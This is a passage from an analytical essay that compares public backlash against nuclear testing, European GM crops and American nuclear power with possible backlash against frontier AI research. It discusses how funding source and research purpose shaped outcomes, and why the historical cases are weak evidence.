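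Much of the GM research that Europe lost continued elsewhere. American field trials increased while European ones collapsed, and farmers worldwide planted about 58.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2002. The backlash changed where companies did their research, but it is less clear that it slowed the technology as a whole.

Public funding for research on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) continued. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research (2001-2010)* (2010) covers 50 projects that received €200 million in grants. An earlier set of projects had received around €70 million, according to CORDIS. The Commission says the later projects addressed the public's main concerns, such as food safety and environmental effects. Research to develop GM crops shrank, while research on their safety had steady support.

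Europeans also distinguished between uses of the same technique. They strongly supported genetic modification in medicine, and medical research kept advancing while agricultural research declined.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which Klee used as a model for an AI mishap, frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. More than 100,000 residents temporarily left the area, and tens of thousands of people protested in Washington that May. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and then required expensive changes to reactors that were running or under construction. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades.

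Reactor orders had nearly stopped before the accident, however. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they later canceled every reactor ordered from 1974 onward. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and construction costs had been climbing for years. On this view, the accident made little difference to an industry already in trouble.

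Some people give public opposition more of the blame, for two reasons. Some of the rise in costs before 1979 came from stricter environmental and safety rules that opponents of nuclear power had helped bring about. The Three Mile Island accident also hurt reactors that utilities had already paid for. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the local government refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant never operated commercially. Costs probably explain most of the fall in orders, while opposition seems to explain more of the delays and cancellations that followed.

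Federal spending on civilian reactor research also fell, to almost nothing by the late 1990s. The government had paid for much of this research, including a planned breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, which would have produced more fuel than it used. President Carter tried to cancel Clinch River in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident, because he feared that its plutonium could help other countries build weapons. Congress ended the project in 1983, largely because of its cost.

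The US Navy kept developing new reactors after Three Mile Island because it still wanted submarines and aircraft carriers that could run for years without refueling. Safety work grew, and within nine months of the accident utilities had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from accidents.

### Whether the purpose of the research decides its fate

These cases suggest that research shrinks when it depends on the market for a product people reject, and continues when a government wants it for security.

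| | Nuclear tests | GM crops in Europe | American nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was angry | Parents, scientists and peace campaigners in many countries | Consumers and environmental groups | People living near reactors and antinuclear groups |
| What the rules covered | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Sales of new crops | Building and running power reactors |
| Who paid for research | Governments, for defense | Mostly large companies | The federal government and reactor makers |
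| What happened to research | It moved underground | Field trials fell by 76% in three years | Civilian research shrank and naval research continued |

The reactor case shows that government money alone doesn't protect research. The purpose of the research seems to have mattered more than who paid for it. The state paid for both civilian and naval reactor research, but only the civilian work depended on utilities eventually buying reactors. Once utilities stopped ordering them, it was harder to justify paying for new civilian designs.

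Nuclear testing comes close to being an exception to this pattern, a case where public anger stopped research that a state wanted for security. From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all tests, including underground ones. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March 1958, which put Washington under strong political pressure. President Eisenhower had worried about his country's image since at least 1954, when he told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

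For 34 months, public opinion helped to restrain weapons research at its most important stage, testing. The halt ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories had pressed for a return to testing throughout the halt.

After the moratorium, the three countries made up for the missing tests. They conducted 228 tests from 1955 to 1958 and 246 from 1959 to 1962, even though the second period included more than two and a half years without any. Test counts are a crude measure of what scientists learned, but the moratorium seems to have postponed much of the work rather than prevented it.

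The moratorium therefore weakens the pattern but doesn't overturn it. A state may pause security research if its main rival does the same, but it is unlikely to stay paused once the rival resumes. Even a temporary halt could matter for AI, because 34 months is longer than the alignment window in the earlier illustration. But if developers caught up as quickly as the weapons laboratories did, the window might close almost as early as it would have without the halt.

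### Which kind of research frontier AI resembles

Private investors and customers fund frontier AI, much as they funded crop research, so a lasting refusal to buy could shrink it. European field trials also fell fast enough to matter within two years, whereas the test ban treaty came nine years after the first major public alarm over fallout, in 1954.

People who dislike AI have mostly kept paying for it, unlike the European shoppers who refused genetically modified food. Like frontier developers, seed companies sold to businesses, but this did not protect them, because farmers had no reason to plant a crop that shoppers would refuse. Frontier developers are less exposed to this pressure. A bank's customers, for example, usually can't tell whether AI wrote its software, so they can't choose a bank that avoids it. Labels could help people refuse AI-generated films or advertisements, but those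 are a small part of what businesses use frontier models for.

General-purpose models also make it hard for the public to cut off funding for research by rejecting one use of it. European companies could stop work on GM crops while medical researchers continued to use the same techniques, but a frontier developer trains one model for chatbots, office work and programming. If parents rejected its chatbot, businesses that used the model for programming would still pay for the next model.

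A seed company gained little from a plant it could not sell, but a frontier developer can use an unsold model to speed up its own research. The developer therefore has a reason to continue even when it cannot sell its models, as long as somebody funds the work.

A government could fund frontier AI research if investors and customers stopped paying for it. States already treat frontier AI as important to national security, which makes it partly like weapons research, but they don't yet pay for most of it. A government would have to replace billions of dollars of private money. A large country could afford that if it believed it was in a race, and it could buy computing power more cheaply if private customers had left. It might fund only military and cybersecurity work, much as the American government kept developing naval reactors while it let civilian reactor research shrink.

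The Joint Chiefs' conditions suggest that a government might respond to public anger in the meantime by ending the harm that voters complain about and promising to protect the research behind it. The White House plan of March 2026 was similar. It would have let states protect children but barred them from regulating AI development.

In one respect, public hostility is more likely to slow AI than it was to slow GM crops. European hostility did not prevent companies from selling GM seeds in the United States, where much of the research already took place. Hostility to AI is strong in the United States, home to most of the leading developers. These developers would find it harder than BASF did to move to a friendlier country, because they depend on huge data centers and American investors. However, they could still sell abroad, and developers in China would not need to move.

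The crop and reactor cases also offer some hope for safety research, which received money and attention while work on new products declined. But the money went to the risks that worried the public. A similar response to AI might fund studies of how chatbots affect children before funding research on keeping advanced models under human control.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

Three cases and a moratorium are too few to show whether the purpose of research, rather than something else, determined how backlash affected it. For example, weapons laboratories worked in secret, while seed companies tested their plants in open fields that protesters could find and destroy. Secrecy might explain the difference in outcomes just as well as national security does. If secrecy is the explanation, frontier developers' research would be fairly safe even without government support, because they also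 work largely out of public view.

The test ban and the moratorium involved the same countries, weapons and officials, so they are not independent cases. Nuclear power provides very little evidence about the effects of backlash if rising costs would have ended reactor orders anyway.

People remember fallout, GM crops and Three Mile Island because public anger was intense and lasted for years. They are less likely to remember a technology that angered people briefly and then spread, or one that researchers gave up before the public had heard of it. Anger would have had little effect on research in either case, so leaving these cases out probably makes backlash look more powerful than it is.

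Including other examples would change the pattern. Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Scientists and regulators restrained some of these without mass protests. She also lists biological weapons, which the United States stopped developing for attack in 1969, when public criticism of chemical and biological weapons was growing, even though the work was secret and state-funded. Officials thought these weapons had little military value, so the country lost little by giving them up, but few governments think the same of frontier AI.
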